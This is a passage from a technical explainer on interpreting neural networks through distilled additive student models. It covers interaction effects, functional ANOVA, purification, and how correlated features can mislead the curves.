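On real data, a researcher can instead make a known change and check whether it appears in the student. Tan and colleagues added 1.0 to the bike-rental label wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the large network and distilled it again. This was a substantial change, since the label appears to be in hundreds of bikes an hour. The original network's error of 0.38 would be implausibly small if the label counted single bikes. The new humidity curve had the expected bump.

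This worked even though the student copied the original network poorly, with an error of 0.92. The interactions the student misses push the output up in some rows and down in others, and much of this averages out over the many rows with similar humidity. A student can therefore get one curve right even when many of its individual predictions are wrong. But an additive model fitted directly to the altered labels should show the same bump, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student's curve reflects what the network learned or only what is in the data.

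An experiment on pneumonia patients is evidence that a student's curves can reflect what its teacher learned. The researchers trained one network on raw measurements and another on categories that medical experts use in their place, such as mild, moderate and high fever. They then trained a student of each network, using only the raw measurements as inputs. The curves of the second network's student had steps at the experts' cut-offs for blood oxygen and breathing rate. The paper shows this in plots and gives no figure for how closely the steps match the cut-offs. But the student never saw the categories, so steps at the right places are hard to explain unless it learned them from the network's outputs.

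### Finding faults in a network

Credit regulations require some features to move a score in only one direction. The credit-scoring company FICO released data for a 2018 competition and encouraged entrants to follow such a rule for 16 features. Tan and colleagues trained a network on these data without enforcing the rules, then used a student to check which ones the network followed. The student's curves ran in the expected direction for 15 features. The exception was the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account. The network's output was supposed to fall as this number grew, but the student's curve rose, as did the curves from partial dependence, averaged SHAP values and averaged gradients.

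The researchers then tested the network directly by setting the feature to a range of values in every record while keeping the other features fixed. For 70% of the records, the network's output rose with the number of months. The curve therefore described the network's behaviour for most applicants, but not all.

The remaining 30% matter for the other 15 features too. A curve that runs in the right direction shows the network's average behavior, but the network may still violate the rule for some applicants. The paper reports querying the network directly only for the feature that failed. A student is a quick way to find a violation, but a lender that has to guarantee the direction for every applicant needs to test the network directly or build the constraint into it.

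The researchers also followed a network's curves through training on a medical dataset. Past the early-stopping point, further training improves a network's fit to its training data but makes it worse on new cases. A large part of the change in the curves after this point was that the logits moved further from zero in both directions. The researchers had expected this overfitting to make the curves bumpier.

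Suppose overfitting multiplies every logit by 1.5. A patient's logit of −2 then becomes −3, and their predicted risk falls from 12% to 5%. The order of the patients stays the same, so measures based only on ranking, such as AUC, would not change. The evidence for this pattern is a video of five features on one dataset. Additive curves would also not show an increase in bumpiness if it occurred mainly in the network's interactions. Measuring the student's fidelity throughout training would help to detect such an increase, because new interactions would make the network harder to copy.

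### Can people use the curves?

In the 2023 journal version, Tan and colleagues tested explanations of the large bike-rental network on 50 people. They were doctoral students in technical subjects or college-educated people who had taken a machine learning course. Each person saw one explanation and answered six questions about it. They had to name the most important feature, rank all the features, describe how rentals depend on the hour, list the features with a positive effect, work out the effect of a change in temperature, and find an error in the data.

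All the explanations were distilled from the same network. In the first stage, 24 people saw either five curves or a decision tree of depth four. The tree used the hour, temperature, year, season and whether it was a working day, so the researchers chose curves for the same five features. A tree of depth six would have predicted rentals about as accurately as the full additive student, but its 64 leaves were too many to read on a page. Another 14 people saw two curves or a tree of depth two, and the last 12 saw a linear model with two weights or a set of five rules.

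| | Five curves | Tree, depth 4 | Two curves | Tree, depth 2 | Two weights | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Described both daily peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Worked out the effect of temperature | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
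| Found the data error | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| Explanation's error on real rentals | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.47 |

Judging by the percentages, about 12 people saw each of the two larger explanations. If so, nine people with the curves noticed that rentals peak in the morning and late afternoon, and nobody with the tree did, which is very unlikely to be chance. About five people with the curves and none with the tree ranked all five features, which is also fairly convincing evidence of a difference. The other differences between the five curves and the larger tree amount to only one to three people. The six-minute gap in times could easily be chance, because times varied so much within each group.

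Participants had trouble calculating from the curves. For the temperature question, they had to work out how predicted rentals change at 11 o'clock when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees. In an additive model the hour doesn't affect the answer, which is the difference between the temperature curve's heights at 15 and 20 degrees. Only a third of those with five curves got it right, and apparently one of the seven with two curves. The answer was easy to compute from the small tree and the linear model, but both were less accurate. Everyone with the linear model also described rentals as rising with the hour, because a single positive weight can't represent two peaks. An analyst who expects readers to do arithmetic should give them a table of the curve's values as well as the plot.

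The study measured how well people understood an explanation rather than the network itself. The curve for the hour averages over working days and weekends, so a person could describe its commuting peaks perfectly and still be wrong about the network's predictions for a Sunday. The task also suited curves, since the most important feature had a shape that is obvious in a plot but awkward to express as a tree. The participants had more technical training than many loan officers or doctors who might have to read such explanations.

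Some curves are also harder to read than others. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate, from one to nine, how much mental effort plots of shape functions required. All 57 had passed a short test of reading line graphs, which another 26 recruits failed. The 144 plots came from three types of additive model fitted to 20 datasets. The number of local peaks and troughs in a curve explained 86.4% of the variance in the plots' average ratings.

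Each average covered at least 12 people, which removes much of the disagreement between individuals and helps explain why a simple count did so well. Kruschel and colleagues also removed all labels and context from the plots, and measured how much effort people felt they used, not whether they understood the curve. Still, if a tree student and a spline student copy a network equally well, the smoother curves are probably easier to read. But smoothing could also hide real jumps, such as the cut-offs in the pneumonia network.

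### What doesn't follow from a curve

A curve doesn't show what causes the outcome. In the pneumonia model, the heart-rate curve is lowest at zero beats a minute, which correctly reflects how the hospital records were coded but makes no medical sense. A change that researchers make to the data can also appear in the curve of a feature it didn't depend on. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, without changing the separate feature for how warm it felt. After they retrained and distilled the network, both features' curves had a bump, and someone who saw only the curves couldn't tell that the change depended only on temperature.

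A curve also doesn't show how the network treats one particular person, because it averages over the network's interactions. If the pneumonia student predicts a risk of 12% and is off by its typical error of 0.35 logits, the network's own prediction is about 9% or 16%. The telescope student's error of 1.78 logits multiplies or divides the odds by about six. To find out how a feature affects one applicant's score, an analyst with access to the network should change that feature and run the network again.

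Like any copy of a network's outputs, the curves also don't show how the network computes those outputs. In the synthetic test, the student has a separate curve for each feature, but the network combines all the features in its layers. Tan and colleagues attribute the network's difficulty in learning a simple sum to this mixing.

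## Interactions an additive student cannot express

An additive student gives each feature a single curve, so it leaves out any part of the network's output that depends on how features combine. When the features are independent, a few averages of the network's output are enough to work out exactly what the student keeps and loses.

### Main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance) splits a function into a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair, a function of each triple, and so on:

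F(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + Σ fⱼₖₗ(xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ) + …

If the features are independent, each term is an average of F minus all the smaller terms it contains:

f₀ = average of F

fⱼ(y) = average of F over inputs with xⱼ = y, minus f₀

fⱼₖ(y, z) = average of F over inputs with xⱼ = y and xₖ = z, minus f₀, fⱼ(y) and fₖ(z)

Statisticians call the one-feature terms main effects. The terms with two or more features are pure interactions, which *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) defines as variation that no smaller set of features can explain.

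Because of these subtractions, every term averages to zero over any one of its features, whatever the values of the others. The product of two different terms therefore also averages to zero, and the squared error of a student with constant b and centred curves gⱼ splits neatly:

average of (F − S)² = (f₀ − b)² + Σ average of (fⱼ − gⱼ)² + variance of all the interactions

The student can reduce the first two parts to zero by setting b to f₀ and each curve to the matching main effect. The last part stays the same whatever the curves are. So the best additive student consists of the constant and the main effects, and its error is the variance of everything else. (With dependent features, these simple averages no longer give the best student, and the decomposition needs a more complicated definition.)

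Suppose a network computes

F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂

and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At any fixed x₁, the product x₁x₂ averages to zero over x₂, so it contributes nothing to either curve. The best additive student is x₁ + x₂ for every value of c. Each feature has a variance of 1/3 and the product has a variance of 1/9, so the student's fidelity is

R² = (2/3) / (2/3 + c²/9) = 6/(6 + c²)

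| c | Best additive student | R² | Slope of the network's output as x₁ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 1.00 | 1 everywhere |
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.86 | between 0 and 2, depending on x₂ |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.40 | between −2 and 4, depending on x₂ |
| −3 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.40 | between −2 and 4, depending on x₂ |

When c is 3, the network's slope in x₁ is 1 + 3x₂, which is negative whenever x₂ is below −1/3. The student's curve for x₁ rises everywhere, but the network's output falls as x₁ increases for a third of all inputs. The student's curves are the same as they would be for a network with no interaction. Low fidelity is the only sign of the interaction, and it is the same for c = 3 and c = −3.

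The range of the features matters as much as the formula. If both features instead run from 0 to 1, the product x₁x₂ averages x₁/2 at a fixed x₁, and its best additive copy is

x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4

This leaves an interaction of (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), which accounts for only a seventh of the product's variance. The student's curves capture the rest, so a reader would see two rising straight lines and a fairly high R² of 0.86, with no sign that the network multiplies its inputs. The output scale also matters, since the logarithm of the same product is log x₁ + log x₂, which has no interaction.

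### Interactions in synthetic and real data

Tan and colleagues tested what happens to the curves when they added interactions to F₁, the additive function from their other synthetic test:

F₂(x) = F₁(x) + x₁x₂ + |x₃|^(2|x₄|) + sec(x₃x₅x₆)

Here sec is one divided by the cosine, and the features are again independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A network with two layers of 512 units learned F₂ with an error of 0.21. The tree and spline students both copied this network with an error of 0.35, several times their error when the function had no interactions.

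The students' curves for x₄ and x₆ changed. Averaged over x₃, the term |x₃|^(2|x₄|) equals 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which has a sharp peak at x₄ = 0, and the curve for x₄ acquired this peak. The curve for x₈, which isn't part of any interaction, stayed the same. So did the curve for x₂, because x₁x₂ averages to zero over x₁ at every value of x₂.

The students' error is about what the formula predicts. The pure interactions in F₂ have a total variance of roughly 0.12, so a perfect additive copy of F₂ would have an error of about 0.35. Nearly all of that variance, 0.11, comes from x₁x₂, so this interaction causes most of the students' loss of fidelity, yet it does not show up in their curves.

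Fidelity also gives only a fairly weak warning here, because the students still explain about 98% of the variance in the network's outputs. But near x₂ = 0, where the true curve for x₂ is flat, the slope of F₂ in x₂ equals x₁, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Nobody knows the true interactions in real data, but an analyst can add pair terms to the student and see how much they help. On the bike-rental data, pair terms cut the student's error in predicting real rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network. If the student's deviations from the network are unrelated to the network's mistakes, an error of 0.60 implies a distance of √(0.60² − 0.38²) = 0.46 from the network. The same calculation gives 0.90 for the student without pairs, close to the measured distance of 0.92. The pair terms therefore probably halved the distance between student and network.

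One of these pairs is the hour and whether the day is a working day. On working days, the network's predicted demand peaks between 7 and 9 a.m. and again between 5 and 7 p.m. At weekends, it is low at those times and highest from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. A single curve for the hour averages these patterns together. The pair term is easy to read because one feature has only two values, so the heat map amounts to two curves, one for each kind of day. Tan and colleagues also found a three-way interaction between these features and temperature, which pair terms can't reproduce.

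The 2023 version of the study compares students with pairwise interactions, students without them, and a single decision tree distilled from the same network. The table gives errors or AUCs on real outcomes.

| Model | Bikeshare (error) | Loan (error) | Magic (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive tree student | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| The same with pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.75 | 82.23 | 79.44 |
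| Decision tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.44 | 79.38 | 78.19 |
| Network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |

On Pneumonia and FICO, the additive student is already as accurate as the network, so there is no gap for pair terms to close. On Magic, the additive student is much less accurate than the network and also trails the decision tree, so interactions seem to matter. Yet the student with pairs has exactly the same AUC and margin of error as the one without. The fitted model may have contained no pair terms, or the figure may be a copying mistake.

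Tan and colleagues conclude that explanations with interactions, such as trees, tend to be more accurate than additive ones. Their table supports this for pair terms on two datasets, but the decision tree beats the additive student on two of the five datasets and loses on three. The tree that reached 0.60 on Bikeshare must also be much larger than the 64-leaf tree, which was already too big to read and only matched the additive student.

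### Main and total effects

An interaction belongs to several features, which makes it hard to say how much each one matters. In the network x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂, with both features between −1 and 1, each main effect accounts for 20% of the output's variance and the interaction for 60%. A measure of main effects gives each feature 20%. A measure of total effects adds the whole interaction to each feature's share and gives each 80%, so the shares add up to 160%. An additive student's curves show only main effects. If the network computed just x₁x₂, both curves would be flat, even though each feature's total effect would be 100%.

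The 2023 paper also applies these two terms to curves, with slightly different meanings. Tan and colleagues define the main effect of x₄ in F₂ as the formula's term for x₄ alone, exp(−2x₄²). The total effect adds the average of the interaction, giving exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2|x₄| + 1). In functional ANOVA, this sum, once centred, is the main effect. That definition is more useful for explaining networks, because a trained network has no formula with a separate term for each feature.

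The researchers compared the tree student, partial dependence and averaged SHAP values on F₂. All three absorbed the interactions into the curves, and averaged SHAP values came closest to the total effects. The paper concludes that the methods allocate interactions slightly differently. But the test's features are independent, so the differences probably come only from estimation error, such as the jaggedness of the trees.

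For a single case, the methods do differ in principle. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, work out how each one treats an interaction:

- Partial dependence includes only the main effect.
- SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved.
- Permutation importance, which measures how the output changes when random values replace a feature, gives every feature the whole of each interaction it takes part in.

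In the network with c = 3, the contributions of x₁ at x₁ = x₂ = 1 are therefore 1, 2.5 and 4.

Permutation importance, SHAP and partial dependence agree on feature importance if a model is additive, so disagreement between them is another warning of interactions. In a random forest that Laberge and colleagues trained on the bike-rental data, permutation importance ranked the working-day feature second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. This pattern would occur if the working-day feature mattered mainly by changing the effect of the hour.

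### Choosing which pairs to add

A table with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Nobody will read 1,225 heat maps, and fitting all of them would invite overfitting, so the analyst has to select a few. The usual method is FAST, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2013 together with the pairwise additive model. Applied to a student, it works like this:

1. Fit the additive student and subtract its outputs from the teacher's. If the student has fitted its curves well, the residuals consist almost entirely of interactions.
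2. For one pair of features, choose a cut on each. The two cuts divide the rows into four groups. Predict the average residual in each group.
3. Try every combination of cuts and keep the one that reduces the squared error most.
4. Repeat this for every pair, rank the pairs by the reduction in error, and keep the best few.
5. Fit a detailed function of each selected pair to the residuals, leaving the one-feature curves fixed.

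FAST saves time by sorting each feature's values into bins. For every pair of features, it builds a table with the number of rows and the sum of the residuals in each cell. Running totals of this table give the four group averages for any two cuts, so it doesn't have to go back to the individual rows.

For the interaction c·x₁x₂ on the range from −1 to 1, the best cuts are both at zero. The resulting group averages, c/4 and −c/4, capture 9/16 of the interaction's variance, which is enough for ranking. FAST is less reliable when an interaction changes sign many times. If the residuals form a four-by-four checkerboard, the best pair of cuts captures only one ninth of the variance, so a strong interaction like this could rank below a weak but simple one.

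Choosing how many pairs to keep is like choosing how many features to use in a sparse linear student. The analyst can add pairs in order of rank and stop when another pair barely improves fidelity on held-out inputs.

TabDistill, a 2026 method by Jia and colleagues, gets its list of interactions from a tabular foundation model instead. This may help predict real outcomes, but an analyst who wants to explain a particular network should look for interactions in that network's outputs, because a different model may have learned different ones. For text, where every word can be a feature, even testing all pairs takes a lot of computation, so surrogates for language models rely on only a few interactions being large.

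### Finding interactions in the weights

An analyst with access to the network's parameters can also search them for interactions. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) starts from the fact that features can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit, either directly or through other units. The network's final output is a weighted sum, so features whose paths don't meet before the output contribute to it separately.

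In an ordinary network nearly every weight is non-zero, and this rule excludes almost nothing. The researchers therefore score each pair by its weights in the first hidden layer:

strength of (j, k) = Σᵢ zᵢ × min(|wᵢⱼ|, |wᵢₖ|)

The sum runs over the units of that layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from feature j to unit i. The number zᵢ measures unit i's influence on the output. It comes from multiplying the absolute values of all later weight matrices, and it is an upper bound on how fast the output can change as the unit's value changes.

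The formula uses the smaller weight because a unit with weights of 2.0 on debt and 0.01 on years employed depends almost entirely on debt. Tsang and colleagues support this choice with a calculation for a single ReLU unit with two inputs and no bias. In the best quadratic approximation to the unit, the coefficient of the product of the two inputs is always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight.

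The same idea extends to larger groups without searching them all. For each unit, the method sorts the features by the size of their weights and proposes the top two, the top three, and so on. With 50 features and a first layer of 140 units, it proposes at most 6,860 candidates of all sizes, compared with 19,600 possible triples alone. To decide how many to keep, the researchers add the groups one by one to an additive model made of small networks until it predicts as well as the full network.

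On ten synthetic functions with known interactions, the pairwise version had, on average, a 92% chance of ranking a truly interacting pair above a pair that didn't interact. Additive Groves, a much slower method that refits tree models with each interaction removed, had an 87% chance, and three other methods had between 70% and 76%.

On California house prices, the top interaction was between longitude and latitude, and two pairwise interactions were enough to close 99% of the gap between an additive model and the full network. Bike rentals required twelve groups of features, with an average of 4.7 features each. For a network trained to distinguish the letters A–M from N–Z, the method found a single interaction among all 16 features.

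These last two results suggest that pair terms are often not enough, though probably less often than the results indicate. The function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ contains only pairs, yet the method often reports it as one three-way interaction. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the network itself may have learned the pairs as a larger interaction.

A bigger problem for explaining an existing network is that the researchers trained their own networks with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. In the main version, they also added small side networks to absorb the effects of single features. A network trained without these measures will have messier weights.

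The score also ignores signs and biases. For example, max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) is z, so two units that each receive a high score can add up to a linear function. Tsang and colleagues consider such exact cancellation very unlikely in practice. It is probably more common for a ReLU unit to be active for every row in the data. Such a unit is linear and creates no interaction, however large its weights. It is therefore safer to treat the listed interactions as candidates, add them to the student, and check whether its fidelity improves.

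### One function, many sets of curves

Once a student has pair terms, its predictions no longer determine its curves. For example, one student could represent the network x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with two rising curves and a pair term, while another could put the whole function into the pair term and have no curves. Their predictions would be identical, but someone reading the second student might conclude that neither feature has an effect of its own.

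Lengerich and colleagues solve this with purification, which moves everything that a single feature can explain out of the pair terms. It works on pair functions stored as tables, as in a student built from trees:

1. Weight each cell of the table by the share of cases that fall into it.
2. Subtract from each row of the table its weighted average, and add that average to the row feature's curve at the same value.
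3. Do the same for the columns and the other feature's curve.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
5. Subtract each curve's average and add it to the constant.

Every amount that leaves one term goes into another, so the predictions never change.

The network in the earlier example outputs 1 for self-employed applicants with a mortgage and 0 for everyone else. The two features are independent, and half of the applicants have each. A student could store this function in one pair table, with a 1 in one cell and 0 in the other three. The row for self-employed applicants averages 0.5, and subtracting that average leaves −0.5 for those without a mortgage and +0.5 for those with one. The columns then average −0.25 and +0.25. After these are subtracted too, the table contains +0.25 for applicants with both features or neither, and −0.25 for applicants with exactly one. The subtracted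 averages move into the two features' curves, which each run from −0.25 to +0.25, and into the constant, which is 0.25.

If the network instead computes "or", outputting 1 for applicants with at least one of the features, purification produces the same two main-effect curves as for "and", but the constant is 0.75 and the signs in the interaction table are reversed.

When the weights are equal along the rows or columns, a single pass is enough. For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues prove that each step at least halves the amount left to move. If the features are independent, the purified curves are again the main effects, so they match the curves of a student without pair terms.

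Purification can change a model's interpretation a lot. One of several models trained to mimic COMPAS used boosted trees with two splits each, which don't favour single-feature curves over pairwise terms. After purification, its curves agreed much better with those of the other models. In a similar model of Californian house prices, the heat map for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean before purification but not after.

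Pairwise additive models usually fit their single-feature curves before their pair terms, so purification has less to move from the pairs into the curves. But in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, purification clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many interactions. Purified curves can also be more jagged than the originals, because noise that was hidden in the pair tables moves into them.

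The result depends on the weights. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, the frequencies in the data, and a mixture of the two, and the size of the effects in the COMPAS models changed noticeably. For a student, the frequencies in the transfer data are the natural choice, since fidelity is measured on the same population.

Unpurified formulas can mislead researchers too. An earlier study simulated genetic data from five formulas, including x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and seemed to show that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas and found that four of them contained an interaction, which was equally strong in all four. The main effects varied, and were three times as strong in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ as in x₁x₂. They interpreted the results more optimistically, as evidence that random forests find an interaction more easily when its features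 also have strong main effects.

### Splitting the inputs into regions

Another way to handle an interaction is to divide the inputs into regions where the network is closer to additive, and fit separate curves in each region. Consider again the network x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂, with the inputs split at x₁ = 0. In the upper half, x₁ averages ½, so the curve for x₂ has a slope of 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. In the lower half, the slope is −0.5, a change of direction that was not visible in the single curve. The unexplained variance falls from 1 to 0.25, and R² rises from 0.40 to 0.85.

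Laberge and colleagues choose such splits automatically with a decision tree, which they call an FD-Tree (for functional decomposition):

1. Take a sample of rows, 600 in their experiments. For every two rows and every feature, run the model on the second row with that feature's value from the first.
2. For each possible split, use these outputs to compute partial dependence curves within each of the two regions.
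3. Measure the average squared gap between the model and the sum of its curves in each region, and choose the split with the smallest total.
4. Split the resulting regions in the same way, up to a chosen depth.

With 10 features, the first step takes 3.6 million runs of the model, so an auditor with only a fixed file of scores can't use the method.

On the bike-rental data, every FD-Tree split first on whether it was a working day. One tree then split the days off at 9 in the morning and the working days at 6. Its regional curves show rush-hour peaks on working days and an afternoon peak on days off. Temperature has little effect early in the morning and the most effect later on days off. Tan and colleagues found interactions among the same three features in a neural network, which suggests that the pattern comes from the data and both kinds of model learned it.

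Laberge and colleagues fitted 540 FD-Trees to 60 models on six datasets. Partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance agreed better within the FD-Trees' regions than within regions from random trees or from ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. But all 60 models were random forests or boosted trees, and a neural network appears only in a toy example. The researchers also did not measure how well an additive student would copy the model in each region. An analyst can check that by training one student per region and comparing their combined fidelity with that of a single student.

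Splitting the input space into regions gives the reader more curves to inspect. With four regions and 12 features, there are 48. A curve can also jump at the border between two regions even where the original model is smooth. Still, an FD-Tree of depth three has at most eight regions, while REALM used 150 regions for Californian house prices.

### Where pairs fail entirely

For some functions, adding pair terms to the student does not help at all. Suppose three independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the network outputs their product. This function is called parity because it depends only on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Knowing two of the features gives no information about the output, because the third is equally likely to keep or reverse the sign. Every main effect and every pair term is therefore zero.

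If a table has 50 features including these three, a student with 50 curves and all 1,225 pair terms still has an R² of zero. FAST can't find the interaction, because the residuals average zero in all four groups for every pair and every choice of cuts. The student needs a term for the correct triple, which is one of 19,600.

An FD-Tree also has trouble here. Two splits on the right features would give four regions in which the output is simply the third feature or its negative, which an additive student could copy perfectly. But after the first split, each region still contains the product of two features, which has no additive part. The first split therefore doesn't shrink the gap, so a method that chooses one split at a time has no basis for selecting it. Tsang and colleagues' method has a better chance, because some hidden unit must combine the three features if the network has learned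 their product.

If a network computes only parity, its additive student has flat curves and zero fidelity, so the failure is obvious. A more realistic danger is missing a weak interaction among three or more features in a network with strong main effects. The additive student might then have an R² of 0.9 and plausible curves. If adding the best pairwise terms leaves the R² at 0.9, the unexplained tenth of the variance probably involves larger groups of features.

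## Correlated features and students that disagree

When a student can't express an interaction, its fidelity drops, which gives the analyst some warning. When features are correlated, a student can attribute an effect to the wrong feature and still match the network's predictions almost perfectly, so its fidelity may not reveal the error.

Suppose a network has two inputs and its output is simply the first one:

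F(x) = x₁

The two features, such as air temperature and how warm it feels, each have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and their correlation is 0.99. The gap x₁ − x₂ then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. The network outputs x₁, so a student that outputs x₂ has an R² of 0.98. But at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the network outputs 1 and this student outputs −1. The transfer data contain no such row, because a gap of 2 is 14 times the gap's standard deviation.

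| Student | R² on real rows | Output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00 | 1 |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.995 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.98 | −1 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.98 | 3 |

Someone reading the last student would conclude that the network's output falls as x₂ rises, although the network ignores x₂.

Least squares would find the first student, since it alone has no error, but training often stops before reaching it. Gradient descent learns the weight on a combination of features at a speed proportional to the combination's variance. The sum x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 3.98 and the gap x₁ − x₂ has a variance of 0.02, so a linear student learns the sum 199 times faster. If its weights start at zero, then by the time it has learned 99% of the sum, it has learned only 2% of the gap, and its weights are 0.51 and 0.48. Moving the remaining weight to x₁ would take about 200 times as long and raise R² by only 0.005.

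### Curves that cancel out

For additive models, the corresponding problem is called concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant and a set of curves, not all zero, that cancel out on every row:

c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

Adding any multiple of these curves to a student leaves its outputs on the data unchanged. *midr* (2025), which describes a method for fitting sums of low-order functions to a black box, accordingly states that a best fit always exists but may not be unique.

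This can happen even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose a building's records include the outdoor temperature and how far that temperature is from 18 degrees. If the temperatures are spread evenly around 18, the correlation between the two features is zero. But a V-shaped curve for temperature has the same effect as a straight line for distance, so a student of the energy network could use either one, or even three times the V minus twice the distance.

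Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ × average over all pairs of |correlation between fⱼ(xⱼ) and fₖ(xₖ)|

Uncorrelated curves can cancel out only if all of them are flat, because the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. A penalty of zero therefore rules out concurvity.

The researchers tested the penalty on neural additive models trained on real or simulated outcomes. In one simulation, the outcome was x₁ and a second feature was irrelevant. With independent features, the models were right with or without the penalty. When the two features were identical, models without the penalty used both, while models with it mostly used one or the other, depending on their random initial weights. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalised models relied on the correct feature more often than not.

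One experiment on Californian house prices compared 60 models trained with the penalty to 60 trained without it. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled out without the penalty and were nearly flat with it. The penalty also made the importance of most features vary less between models, but it raised the average error from about 0.58 to 0.64. For strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, however, each feature's importance fell into two clusters under the penalty, because some models relied on one feature and some on the other. Each penalised model is easier to read, but two of them can still assign importance to different features.

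The penalty can also make a student misrepresent its teacher. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.9. The correct curves are correlated, so the penalty applies to them. A linear student can avoid it only by dropping a feature. The result is 1.9x₁, which has an R² of 0.95 but omits one of the two features the network uses. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) makes the same objection to any decomposition that forces the main effects to be uncorrelated.

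### How the lasso chooses between twins

If two features are identical, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) give the same outputs and the same lasso penalty, so the objective has the same value for all three. A penalty on squared weights would be lower for (0.5, 0.5), because 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1².

With near-twins, the lasso usually has a unique solution, but it can depend on which rows happen to be in the sample. Suppose the network's output is ½x₁ + ½x₂ plus a part with variance 1 that is unrelated to the twins and that the student can't reproduce. The twins' correlation is again 0.99, and λ = 0.5. Let c₁ and c₂ be the average products of each twin with the network's output. The lasso drops the weaker twin if c₁ and c₂ differ by more than about 0.005. In samples of 200 rows, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the lasso drops one twin in about 60% of samples.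 It is equally likely to drop either one, though the network uses them equally. With 20,000 rows, the standard deviation falls to 0.001 and the lasso almost always keeps both.

Even when the network uses only x₁, the lasso keeps x₂ and drops x₁ in about 7% of 200-row samples. Larger samples also make this error less common, so being able to label new inputs with the network is an advantage.

### Different algorithms, different curves

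The fitting algorithm can also change the curves, as it did on the intensive-care records. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* covers ten classification datasets in all, with five random splits of each. Five of the nine fitting methods had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, so accuracy was little help in choosing among them.

Additive models trained on the same data sometimes had different curves. The researchers predicted re-arrest from the COMPAS records with splines and with a greedy version of the explainable boosting machine, which always grows its next tree on the most useful feature. The greedy model showed essentially no effect of race and the splines showed a strong one, although their AUCs were nearly equal (74.5% and 74.3%, respectively). Like the lasso, greedy boosting gives little weight to a feature if a stronger correlated feature carries the same signal. Another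 model had a flat curve for length of stay, while the spline curve rose steeply.

Other differences came from the shapes each method can fit. In the intensive-care data, one feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Doctors often don't measure it in healthier patients, and the dataset uses the average, 332, for missing values. The boosted trees showed a sharp drop in risk at 332, but the spline couldn't represent that drop and was distorted between 300 and 600.

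The experiment most relevant to distillation used labels generated by additive models, so the researchers knew the true curves. Each method tended to do best when the labels came from a model of its own kind. When a spline model generated the labels, boosted trees still put a jump in the blood-pressure curve at 225, where the true curve was smooth. A tree student of a smooth network could presumably have false jumps too.

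The paper recommends tree-based additive models, particularly the ordinary explainable boosting machine and a version of XGBoost restricted to one feature per tree. This is reasonable advice for exploring data, but it rests partly on criteria that don't suit a student. The overall ranking scores models higher for spreading their predictions over many features, because a bias can go unnoticed when a greedy model assigns it to a correlated feature. But if a network uses only one of two correlated features, a student that divides the credit between them describes the network incorrectly.

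### The set of good models

Rather than compare a few algorithms, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, try to describe every additive model that fits nearly as well as the best one. This is called the Rashomon set. In their models each curve is a step function, so the whole model is a list of weights w, one for each step. Near the best weights w*, the loss is roughly quadratic, and the good models fill an ellipsoid:

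½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ tolerance

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Zhong and colleagues start from this ellipsoid and adjust it to cover as much of the true set as possible while including few models outside it.

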